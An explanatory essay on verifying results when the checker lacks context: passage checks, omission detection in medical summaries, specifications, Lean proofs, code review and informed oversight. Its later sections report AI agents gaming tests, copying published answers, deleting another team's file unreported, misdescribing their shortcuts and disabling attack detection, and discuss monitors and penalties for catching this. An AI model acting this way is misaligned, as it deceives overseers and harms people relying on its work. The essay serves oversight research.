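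Yu and colleagues credit the passage checks with most of the system's advantage, and this holds for locating errors. The full system scored 0.404 at marking the faulty words, compared with 0.081 for a single prompt containing the whole text and the answer. But the single prompt did almost as well as the passage checks alone at deciding whether an answer contained any error (0.727 versus 0.740). The texts were also fairly short, often dozens of sentences. For a 300-page contract, the last step would need a checker who can take in all 300 pages.

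Another approach gives the checker every passage from the start but only one step to judge at a time. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a model answers questions by linking facts from several passages, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A separate checker judges each step with all ten passages and the earlier steps in view, and the model revises any step that fails. Accuracy was on average 8.8 points higher than with the best alternative tested. Kwon and colleagues had first removed questions whose answers they could not trace through single facts in the passages, between 3 and 14 percent of each collection, so the gain applies only to questions that can be broken into such facts.

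### Claims about whole books

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books in stages. It summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge the summary of a short section against that section without reading the rest of the book.

A judge who has read only one passage can tell whether its summary is accurate but may not know which details to keep. Suppose a character in chapter 3 hides a letter that becomes central to the plot in chapter 30. A judge who has read only chapter 3 could reasonably approve a summary that leaves the letter out. The model that combines the summaries then receives no mention of the letter, and the final summary may not explain the ending.

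Two projects in 2024, *FABLES* and *NoCha*, relied on people who had read the whole book. For *FABLES*, these readers judged claims taken from AI-written summaries. For *NoCha*, readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about recent fiction, each with one true and one false claim. The books are up to 336,000 tokens long, according to *CLIPPER* (2025). A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so a model that accepts every claim scores zero, and one that guesses scores 25 percent on average.

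*CLIPPER* adds a test of 1,000 claim pairs from 53 books. Half of the claims concern a single chapter and half concern the whole book, so the two kinds can be compared. The paper describes the *NoCha* claims as much harder to verify than its own.

Claims often share wording with the text they describe, so a search for similar passages can find some of the evidence. *PRELUDE* (2025) tries to avoid this by asking whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the book. A backstory about a character's childhood may conflict with the character's behavior in many later scenes that never mention that childhood. *PRELUDE* reported that the task was not getting easier for newer models, but it tested only models available by August 2025, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

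### What a summary leaves out

All these checks start from a claim in the report or summary, so they can't detect omissions. Every sentence of a summary can be true and supported by a passage even though the summary leaves out the most important fact.

Suppose a hospital summary correctly states that a patient had pneumonia and went home on antibiotics, but leaves out a rash that appeared after the first dose of penicillin. A checker can find the omission by reading the whole summary, which is short, and the one line of the record that mentions the rash, but has to read the later notes to judge whether the omission matters. If a later note traces the rash to a new soap, leaving it out may have been sensible, but if nothing explains the rash, the next doctor needs to know about it.

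Omissions may be more common than unsupported statements in medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five statements that the record did not support. In another review, 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42 percent had unsupported statements.

Lin and colleagues search for omissions in two steps. They identify the important sentences in the record, then check which of those the summary fails to cover. Only the first step requires the whole record. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict whether a clinician's summary covered a given sentence in the notes. The model scores each sentence in the context of the rest of the record. A language model then compares the 100 highest-scoring sentences with the new summary and reports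 those that are missing. To check each sentence, it needs only that sentence and the summary.

Two clinicians reviewed ten suspected omissions from each of 25 stays, with the complete notes available. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as important. The average was 3.3 when GPT-5 mini judged importance instead of the trained model. The review covered only suspected omissions, so it does not show how many others the system missed. A model trained on past summaries may also give a low score to a rare but vital fact, or to something clinicians often forget to include.

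The coverage judgment can be difficult too, even for a single known fact. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for coverage by changing the source. They might change "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds" and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary. If $X$ is the source, $X'$ the changed version and $S$ the summary, the measure is

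$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X'),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A summary that includes the figure should become less likely after the change, while one that omits it should be less affected.

They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. Given one summary of each kind, picked at random, the method ranked the one with the omission as more suspicious 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. The best method that did not alter the source reached 64 percent, though the comparison used mostly small models. Much of the signal came from wording. A simpler version that altered one fact at a time scored 71 to 78 percent, but this fell to 59 to 62 percent when they corrected for the effect of rephrasing the source without changing its meaning.

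Karkehabadi and colleagues' method does not choose which facts to look for. For the hospital summary, someone would have to suspect that the rash mattered before using the test to look for it.

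## Specifications and formal proofs in place of context

Checking a medical summary for omissions works only if someone has decided which facts it must contain. Programmers often decide in advance what a part of a program must do and write this down as a *specification*. A checker can then compare the part with its specification without knowing the rest of the program, and people who use the part can rely on the specification without reading the part itself.

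### A function checked alone

Suppose a company's payment program contains this function, which finds the earliest date in a list:

```
def earliest(dates):
    r = dates[0]
    for d in dates:
        if d < r:
            r = d
    return r
```

The specification's *precondition*, which must hold before the function runs, is that the list contains at least one date. Its *postcondition*, which must hold afterwards, is that the result is in the list and no date in the list is earlier than the result.

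To check the function, the checker looks for a fact that stays true throughout the loop, which here is that `r` comes from the list and no date examined so far is earlier than `r`. This is true at the start, because `r` is the first date and the loop has not examined any yet. Each pass keeps it true, because `r` changes only when the loop finds an earlier date. At the end the loop has examined every date, so the postcondition holds. The checker has read six lines of code and two conditions, and would read no more even if the payment program had a million lines.

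Suppose another part of the program calls `earliest` to decide when to send a payment reminder. Whoever checks that part must show that the list it passes is never empty, and can then assume the postcondition without reading the loop. If a programmer later replaces the loop with a faster method that meets the same specification, nobody has to check the reminder code again.

Because of the precondition, the second checker, rather than the first, must determine whether the list can be empty. The six lines don't show this, but someone who knows the payment program may know that the list is sometimes empty because a new customer has no payments scheduled.

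### What a part leaves untouched

Suppose a programmer rewrites `earliest` to sort the list and return its first item. The new version returns the right date, so it meets the specification, which covers only the return value. But if it sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy, it reorders the dates. If the caller keeps the payment amounts in a second list, in the same order as the original dates, the amounts and dates no longer match, and the company pays the wrong sums.

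Nobody could list everything a function leaves alone, because that is nearly everything in the computer's memory. *Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, makes the list unnecessary. In this logic, $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ means that if $P$ holds before the command $C$ runs, then $C$ runs without a memory error, and $Q$ holds if it finishes. The expression $P * R$ means that the memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with $P$ true of one and $R$ true of the other. The *frame rule* is

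$$\frac{\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}}{\{P*R\}\;C\;\{Q*R\}}$$

Anyone who has proved the top line can add any fact $R$ about separate memory, and $R$ will still be true afterwards. (The command must also not assign a new value to any variable that $R$ mentions.)

For example, let $C$ store the number 4 at address $x$. Write $x\mapsto 3$ for a piece of memory that consists of one cell, at address $x$, containing 3. A checker can prove $\{x\mapsto 3\}\,C\,\{x\mapsto 4\}$ by looking at the command alone. If a cell at address $y$ contains 7, the frame rule gives

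$$\{x\mapsto 3 * y\mapsto 7\}\;C\;\{x\mapsto 4 * y\mapsto 7\},$$

although the checker of $C$ had never heard of $y$. The rule works because the precondition must cover every existing cell that the command uses. If $C$ also wrote to $y$, nobody could prove the top line from $x\mapsto 3$.

The frame rule does not apply if $x$ and $y$ name the same cell, because one cell cannot be in two parts that don't overlap. Storing 4 at $x$ would then change what is at $y$. Whether two names refer to the same cell depends on the code that created them, which may be far away, so someone has to determine this where the parts are combined. In the payment program, the function's precondition covers the list of dates, so the frame rule protects the amounts but not the dates. The postcondition must also require that the dates keep their order, and the sorting version then fails its check.

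Two parts can also share a setting that neither specification mentions. Suppose one function prints invoices in the program's current currency, and another converts prices and also sets the current currency to dollars. Each works when tested alone, but if the second runs before the first, a British customer gets an invoice in dollars. In separation logic, both preconditions would have to mention the setting, because otherwise neither function could be verified. A reviewer could then see that the two functions use the same memory, but would need to know the program to decide which one should change.

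Some programming languages enforce much of this separation themselves. Rust, for instance, normally lets only one part of a program change a piece of memory at a time. In many cases, Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs, uses this rule to avoid reasoning about memory at all, according to the website of Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checkable proofs.

### What Lean's kernel reads

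In a machine-checked proof, the theorem's statement is the specification and the proof is the part to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems proved this way and more than 100,000 definitions.

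In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* decides whether to accept a proof. People and AI systems can use any tools to find one. The Lean Language Reference explains that the kernel checks whatever these tools produce, so a bug in them does not make Lean unsound.

The kernel works through a series of *declarations*. A theorem's declaration consists of a name, a statement and a proof. The kernel also keeps an *environment*, where it can look up other declarations by name. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing checkers, the kernel works out what the proof establishes and tests whether this matches the statement, after unfolding definitions and doing any calculations.

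Suppose the environment contains a theorem called `even_square`: for every whole number $n$, if $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is even. A new theorem states that 36 is even. Its proof applies `even_square` to the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. The kernel looks up the statement of `even_square`, confirms that the second item proves that 6 is even, and concludes that $6^2$ is even. It then calculates $6^2$ to confirm that this conclusion matches the new theorem.

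The kernel needed the statement of `even_square` but not its proof, just as the payment program's checker needed the postcondition but not the loop. For the same reason, when someone changes only a proof, Lean doesn't have to rebuild the files that use the theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference's *The Module System*. In a demonstration in the Zulip Chat Archive of Lean users' discussions, a developer edits a proof in the middle of Mathlib and the rebuild finishes at once. Definitions are different because the kernel may have to unfold them.

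Checking informal reasoning against only its premises is similar, except that a model has to infer what each step relies on. A Lean proof refers to every earlier result it uses, and the kernel rejects a step if one is missing.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

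The statement, however, is short enough for people to read. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which takes a complex number $s$ and is closely connected to the distribution of primes. In ordinary notation, the Lean version states that for every $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\ne 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

To judge whether this is the Riemann hypothesis, a reader has to know how Mathlib defines the zeta function and why the condition $s\ne1$ is there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. The condition keeps that value from affecting the theorem.

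Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

The checkers still had to confirm that Alpöge's library proved this statement and not a similar one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a dishonest author could redefine a basic term deep in a library, where no referee will look, or replace a letter with a similar-looking character. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared this version with the library's. The main one, `comparator`, checks that the wording of the theorem and every definition it depends on match. It also rejects proofs that add their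 own axioms, because an author could use one to assume the conclusion.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows how much smaller the statement is than the proof. The release contained five theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. The file with the five statements and the Mathlib material behind them had 51,692 declarations, while the full proof had 1,468,418 and took up about 62 gigabytes. One checker verified the full proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. The checkers processed the whole file, but each check required only one declaration and the entries it referred to.

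Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its theorem statements were identical to the original's. The new proof needed a full machine check, and it passed all six kernels that Rubinstein ran. But people who had already checked the statements had nothing new to read.

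Understanding the proof takes much longer than checking it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide to the argument for the zeta function with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 claims it does not prove, and takes some other results from the Lean code. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the theorem was true well before they could explain why.

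All this depends on the checkers having no exploitable bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it passed both because each had a different bug. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

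Lean's developers responded by adding kernels with their own correctness proofs. One of them, con-leche, was the faster of the two checkers Sutherland timed. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote con-leche and proved that everything it accepts is consistent with standard set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. For a proof that has passed several such kernels, a mistake in the statement is now a more realistic worry than a mistake in the checking.

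### Whether the statement is the right one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, begins with an apparent statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n\ge3$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody can prove it.

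A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be provable. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. Suppose the statement requires primes $p$ and $q$ with $p+q-n=0$ instead of $p+q=n$. For $n=20$, $p=q=3$ qualifies, since $6-20$ counts as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards, so the proof is trivial, and the version Karazoupis submitted passed all six kernels.

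These statements fit on a line, and a Lean expert could spot either mistake. Others are much longer, because Mathlib does not yet contain all the definitions they need. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

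Xena regards the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof does rule out some mistakes. If someone had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But if one entry on the list were too broad, the theorem would be weaker and still provable, like the altered Goldbach conjecture, so someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

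Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena counted around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

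Even when the statement matches, the check covers only the Lean proof, not the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the code, so it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who wants to rely on a step in the paper has to check that step separately.

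De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that, early that year, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Here too, the proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification. If a specification required only that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, a program that never compressed anything would meet it.

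The same can happen with `earliest`. If its postcondition required only that no date in the list be earlier than the result, a function that always returned 1 January 1900 would pass, as long as every payment was later. Requiring the result to be in the list fixes this, and a careful checker could suggest that from the specification alone. But if the list also contains payments that customers have cancelled, the function meets its full specification and the company still sends reminders for payments that nobody owes. Only someone who knows what the list contains and what the reminders are for would notice.

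The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that Lean cannot determine whether a statement is the intended one. It recommends writing the statement in a trusted environment, then treating an unreviewed AI-generated proof as if it might be deliberately deceptive. So anyone can supply the proof, but the specification has to come from someone who has the context and whom the checker trusts. This still involves selection, but the person now chooses what the result must satisfy instead of which excerpts to show.

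### A specification that nobody enforced

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one piece of software did not follow its specification. During the flight to Mars, the orbiter fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. Software on the ground calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was. The specification required the file to give the push in newton-seconds.

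The file gave it in pound-seconds instead, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. NASA later estimated that its closest approach was 57 kilometres, too low for the orbiter to survive, since the minimum was about 80.

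The navigators relied on the specification instead of reading the software that produced the file, as a specification is meant to allow. This works only if someone checks the software against the specification. According to NASA (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly, and the investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing.

The missing check would have needed little context, though slightly more than the specification and the file. A value of 10 looks as plausible in pound-seconds as in newton-seconds, so a checker would also have needed to know how hard the thrusters push or have a second calculation to compare with. The spacecraft's onboard software provided one by doing the same calculation in the right units.

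Without that check, finding the fault required much broader knowledge. The navigators could see that something was wrong within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, but they could not directly measure most of the push, which was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, had not taken part in testing the ground software, and did not know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending its own figures back to Earth. NASA's investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have revealed the error.

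### Code review

Most programs have no complete specification, so programmers check each other's changes by reading them. In a *code review*, the reviewer usually starts with the author's short description of the change and the *diff*, a list of the lines added and removed. A program selects these lines by a simple rule that leaves out all the code the change affects but does not alter.

If a programmer replaces the loop in `earliest` with a sort, the diff shows a few lines that clearly return the earliest date. It doesn't show the code that matches dates to amounts, which is in another file. A reviewer who sees only the diff may well approve it. To find the fault, the reviewer has to find out which other parts of the program use the list.

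Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, analysed 900 review comments from three large open-source projects and sorted what the reviewers wanted to know into seven groups. Among other things, reviewers asked why the author had made a change, whether they themselves had understood it correctly, and where the program used the functions and variables it affected. A precise specification could answer many questions about use, but the reason for a change usually lies outside the code.

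A program can find some of the missing context for the reviewer. For instance, it can list every place that calls `earliest`, so the reviewer reads perhaps ten short passages instead of a million lines. But it would probably miss a connection through a file that one program writes and another reads, which is the kind that failed on the Mars Climate Orbiter.

An AI reviewer could read far more of the surrounding code than a person would, but the experiments on written reasoning give no simple rule for how much to provide. For code, the right amount probably depends on the change. A mistake in a formula may be visible in the diff, and extra files could distract the reviewer from it. The one file that matters for the change to `earliest` is not in the diff, so the reviewer can't check that change from the diff alone, however carefully it reads.

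Formal proofs can reduce what reviewers have to check. In Tau Ceti, the library that contains Axiom's statement of the classification, AI systems write and review the code, people set the direction, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The reviewers therefore don't have to look for gaps in the proofs and can focus on the definitions, where a mistake could pass every kernel.

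## Faults that do not show in the result

Lean's kernel can accept a proof without any record of how its author found it. Other results are harder to judge without knowing their history. An essay may be worthless because its author copied it, and a passed test may mean nothing because someone changed the test. These faults lie in how the result relates to something outside it, so a checker who has only the result will not find them by reading more carefully, and checking can take even more context than producing the result did.

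### Numbers that are easier to make than to check

Anyone can multiply the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633. Suppose a checker receives only 8,633 and has to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. The checker can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will find the first factor at 89, the 24th prime. If the producer also supplies 89 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime.

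Extra effort makes up for missing factors when the number is small, but not when it is large. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks a reader to recover them. No fast general method for this is publicly known, but a reader who somehow found the factors could confirm them in a split second. Cook uses this example to show that checking can be far easier than producing. But if the task is to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, the same facts make production easy and checking practically impossible, because the producer now starts with the factors and the checker doesn't.

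The two factors work like a certificate that an honest producer can hand over. Some good results have no such certificate. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article in an online encyclopedia, gives two examples that use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which nobody knows how to reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns any text into a string of 256 bits. In a simplified version of the first example, a client wants a string that SHA-256 produces from some 20-character text. Nobody can tell by looking at a string whether it qualifies, but the producer can prove that it does by showing the text.

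Suppose the client wants a string that is *not* the SHA-256 hash of any 20-character text. An honest producer records 256 coin tosses, which almost certainly meet the requirement. A dishonest producer hashes a 20-character text. The client can't tell which string is faulty, because both look equally random and there are far too many texts to try. The dishonest producer's text would prove the fault, but the honest producer can't prove that no such text exists for the other string. As a comment on the Arbital article points out, cases like this have short proofs that a result is bad but none that it is good. The honest producer could toss the coin in front of the client, but this remedy does not seem to work for very different problems.

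### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a general version of this difficulty, which he called the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer (his word for the checker) trains an AI system by scoring its work. Even an overseer more capable than the system may miss a fault, because the system can find information while working that the overseer never sees.

His example was plagiarism. Suppose the system has to write an original essay using a library of a million books, and copies the essay from one of them. The overseer can judge the style and the argument from the essay alone, but not whether it is original. An overseer who has time to compare it with ten random books has a one in 100,000 chance of including the right one. The system needed one book to produce the essay, while an overseer working alone may need all of them. If someone names the book, the overseer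 needs only that one.

An overseer who can't tell a copied essay from an equally good original has to give both the same score, and if copying is easier, training will favour it. Christiano concluded that the overseer must know what the system knows. The score for an action $a$ is the overseer's estimate of its value,

$$r(a)=\mathbb E[U(a)],$$

and training pushes the system towards actions with high scores. If the overseer knows everything relevant that the system knows, the highest-scoring action is also the best one that the system could have identified. But if the system has information that an essay is a copy and the overseer does not, the highest score can go to work that the system could have identified as bad.

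In a later post, Christiano used the example of a system that defends a computer network. The overseer gives it a high score when no attack seems to have succeeded. The system can earn that score by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. An overseer who doesn't know what the bits crossing the network will do at the other end may see every one of them and still not notice. Some of the system's knowledge also comes from its training and is closer to skill than to context, so giving the overseer the same documents will not transfer it.

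A reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it did not understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and an overseer with this rule would never allow them. The reader also suggested letting the overseer study the system's training data. Christiano thought some access to the data might make the problem solvable, but he saw no guarantee that the overseer would learn as much from it as the system had.

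Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what it means for one party to be better informed than another. Let $\mathbb E^1$ be the checker's expectations, $\mathbb E^2$ the producer's, and $\mathbb E$ those of an onlooker. From the onlooker's point of view, the checker *dominates* the producer if

$$\mathbb E[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb E^1,\mathbb E^2)]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E^1[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb E^1,\mathbb E^2)\big]$$

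for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of expectations. In other words, an onlooker who learns what both parties believe still goes by the checker's beliefs. Let $X$ be 1 if the essay is a copy and 0 otherwise. If the checker thinks there is a 1 percent chance of copying, the producer thinks there is a 99 percent chance, and the onlooker would side with the producer, then the checker does not know enough.

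The definition also has to cover a producer that cannot report its beliefs. Suppose a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime. Christiano would say the program "knows" that 113,327 is prime, even if it cannot answer questions. By the same reasoning, a system "knows" the source of its essay if different wording in the book would have changed the wording of the essay. The checker has to match all such knowledge, which is a demanding standard.

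### A finding chosen from many

Suppose a report states that a dietary supplement improved sleep among women over 60, and that chance alone would produce a result this strong in only 4 out of 1,000 studies. The report includes the data and calculations, and a checker who repeats the calculations gets the same figures.

But the researcher ran 200 analyses, on different groups of people and different measures of sleep, and reported only this one. If the supplement does nothing and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks this strong is

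$$1-0.996^{200}\approx 0.55.$$

The finding is therefore very weak evidence, even though the report contains no false statements or arithmetic mistakes. The only missing context is the number of analyses. A checker who knew there had been 200 could accept only results that chance would produce at most once in 4,000 studies, which would keep the risk of any false finding below 5 percent.

An honest researcher who ran only one analysis is in the same position as the producer who tossed a coin, because the report cannot prove that there were no others. The researcher can avoid this by registering the analysis plan with someone else before seeing the data, so that the checker can compare the report with the plan.

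### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Suppose a faulty version of the function `earliest` returns the first date in a list instead of the earliest one. A test that runs it on a list with 3 May followed by 1 May fails, because the function returns 3 May instead of 1 May. An AI agent told to make every test pass can repair the function or swap the two dates in the test. Its report that every test passes is true either way. A checker who kept the original test can find the change in seconds, but one who has only the report and the new files may not suspect anything.

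Cheating sometimes leaves no trace in the result. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 AI models on 23 security puzzles in which the answer is a secret string. The string is the same whether a model solves the puzzle or finds a published solution. With ordinary instructions, the models gave the right answer 41.5 percent of the time, including 26.1 percent of the time when they did so without cheating. A checker that only compared strings would have accepted all of these right answers, even though more than a third involved cheating.

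Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often current agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates depend on the scenarios, so they may not match those in everyday work. But even at 0.8 percent, a company that gave agents a thousand such tasks a day could expect about eight cases of cheating daily.

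In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check of the free space would have passed. To find the fault, the checker had to know who else was using the store.

Users also report AI agents tampering with tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents, and 45 of its 3,607 incidents involve test tampering. The reports are unverified and include only cases that a user noticed, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

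What an agent learns about the check can affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When agents were told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated.

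### Explanations from the producer

Asking the producer is the simplest remedy, but the answers can be unreliable. In security tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, all five models tested took forbidden shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. A checker who relied on those answers would have missed many of the cases.

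Training could reward a system for explaining its work, but a simple version fails. Suppose a copied essay scores 10 if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the overseer learns it is a copy, and a full explanation adds 3 points. The system gets 10 points if it doesn't explain and 5 if it does, so training favours not explaining. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes that the overseer score the essay before reading its explanation, using only what it learned from earlier explanations, and reward the explanation only if it contains something new.

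The first copied essay with an explanation would then earn 13 points. When the system copies again, the overseer already knows the trick, so the essay scores 2 and the explanation earns nothing. The system gains nothing by keeping the trick secret for later, because training treats each essay as a separate episode and rewards only what happens within it.

For this to work, an explanation has to help the overseer recognise other cases. An explanation of how the system disguises copied passages might help the overseer catch thousands of essays, whereas "I copied page 40 of this book" exposes only one. Saunders sees other limits. Explaining a deception may be harder than carrying it out, so the system could for a time deceive the overseer without being able to explain how. Some deceptions may have no explanation that helps with other cases. The system also earns the reward for each kind of explanation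 only once, which provides little training signal.

### A record of the work

A record of how the producer worked can reveal faults that an explanation leaves out. For the essay, the record would list the books the system opened. Christiano pointed out that this works if the system looks things up, but not if it memorised a book during training. For the sleep study, the record would list all 200 analyses, provided the researcher could not run some of them on another computer.

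Researchers found much of the cheating described above by examining records. Kouremetis audited 1,518 of them individually. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flag any cheating. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may still have missed some cheating, the institute describes the rates it found as lower bounds.

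A monitor reading a record of this kind has to know the rules of the task and read everything the model did, which can be far longer than the answer, so the check is no longer narrow. Another approach is to arrange the task so that cheating leaves a clear sign. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on people or AI models, which can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. The method works because whoever sets the task already knows what the cheat looks like. It is a good way to measure how readily a model cheats, but it will not reveal a shortcut that nobody planted.

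### An opponent who knows what the producer knew

As in debate, an opponent with broad context can point out a fault the checker would never have found. For example, an opponent who has read the whole library can name the book, and the checker then compares two passages. Christiano makes the same point about software, where it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw but usually quite easy to confirm one that someone else has pointed out.

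The opponent has to know the relevant fact, though, and ability alone may not provide it. If an AI system memorised the book during training, a second copy of the system can probably recognise it too. But without a record, an opponent as able as the researcher in the sleep study cannot work out how many analyses there were. In the SHA-256 example, even an exact copy of the dishonest producer would not help if the producer picked the text at random, because the copy would pick a different text. The opponent would have had to see the producer make the choice.

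*Towards formalizing universality* suggests training the debaters alongside the system they are meant to check. The debaters could then share the system's internal values throughout training and refer to individual training examples. This might give them much of what the system learned, including things it could not put into words. Christiano did not expect this or his other suggestions to be enough without some further mechanism.

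### Rare checks with large penalties

A checker who seldom finds faults can try to compensate by punishing the ones they do find more severely. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about criminal law in 1789, and William Saunders applies it to AI systems in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. To check whether a system copied an essay from books, the overseer compares the essay with a few books chosen at random and gives the system a very large negative score if it finds copying.

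Suppose honest work scores 0 and copying that goes unnoticed scores $g$. If the overseer detects copying with probability $p$ and then gives a penalty of $L$, the expected score for copying is

$$(1-p)\,g-pL.$$

This is below zero when

$$L>\frac{g\,(1-p)}{p}.$$

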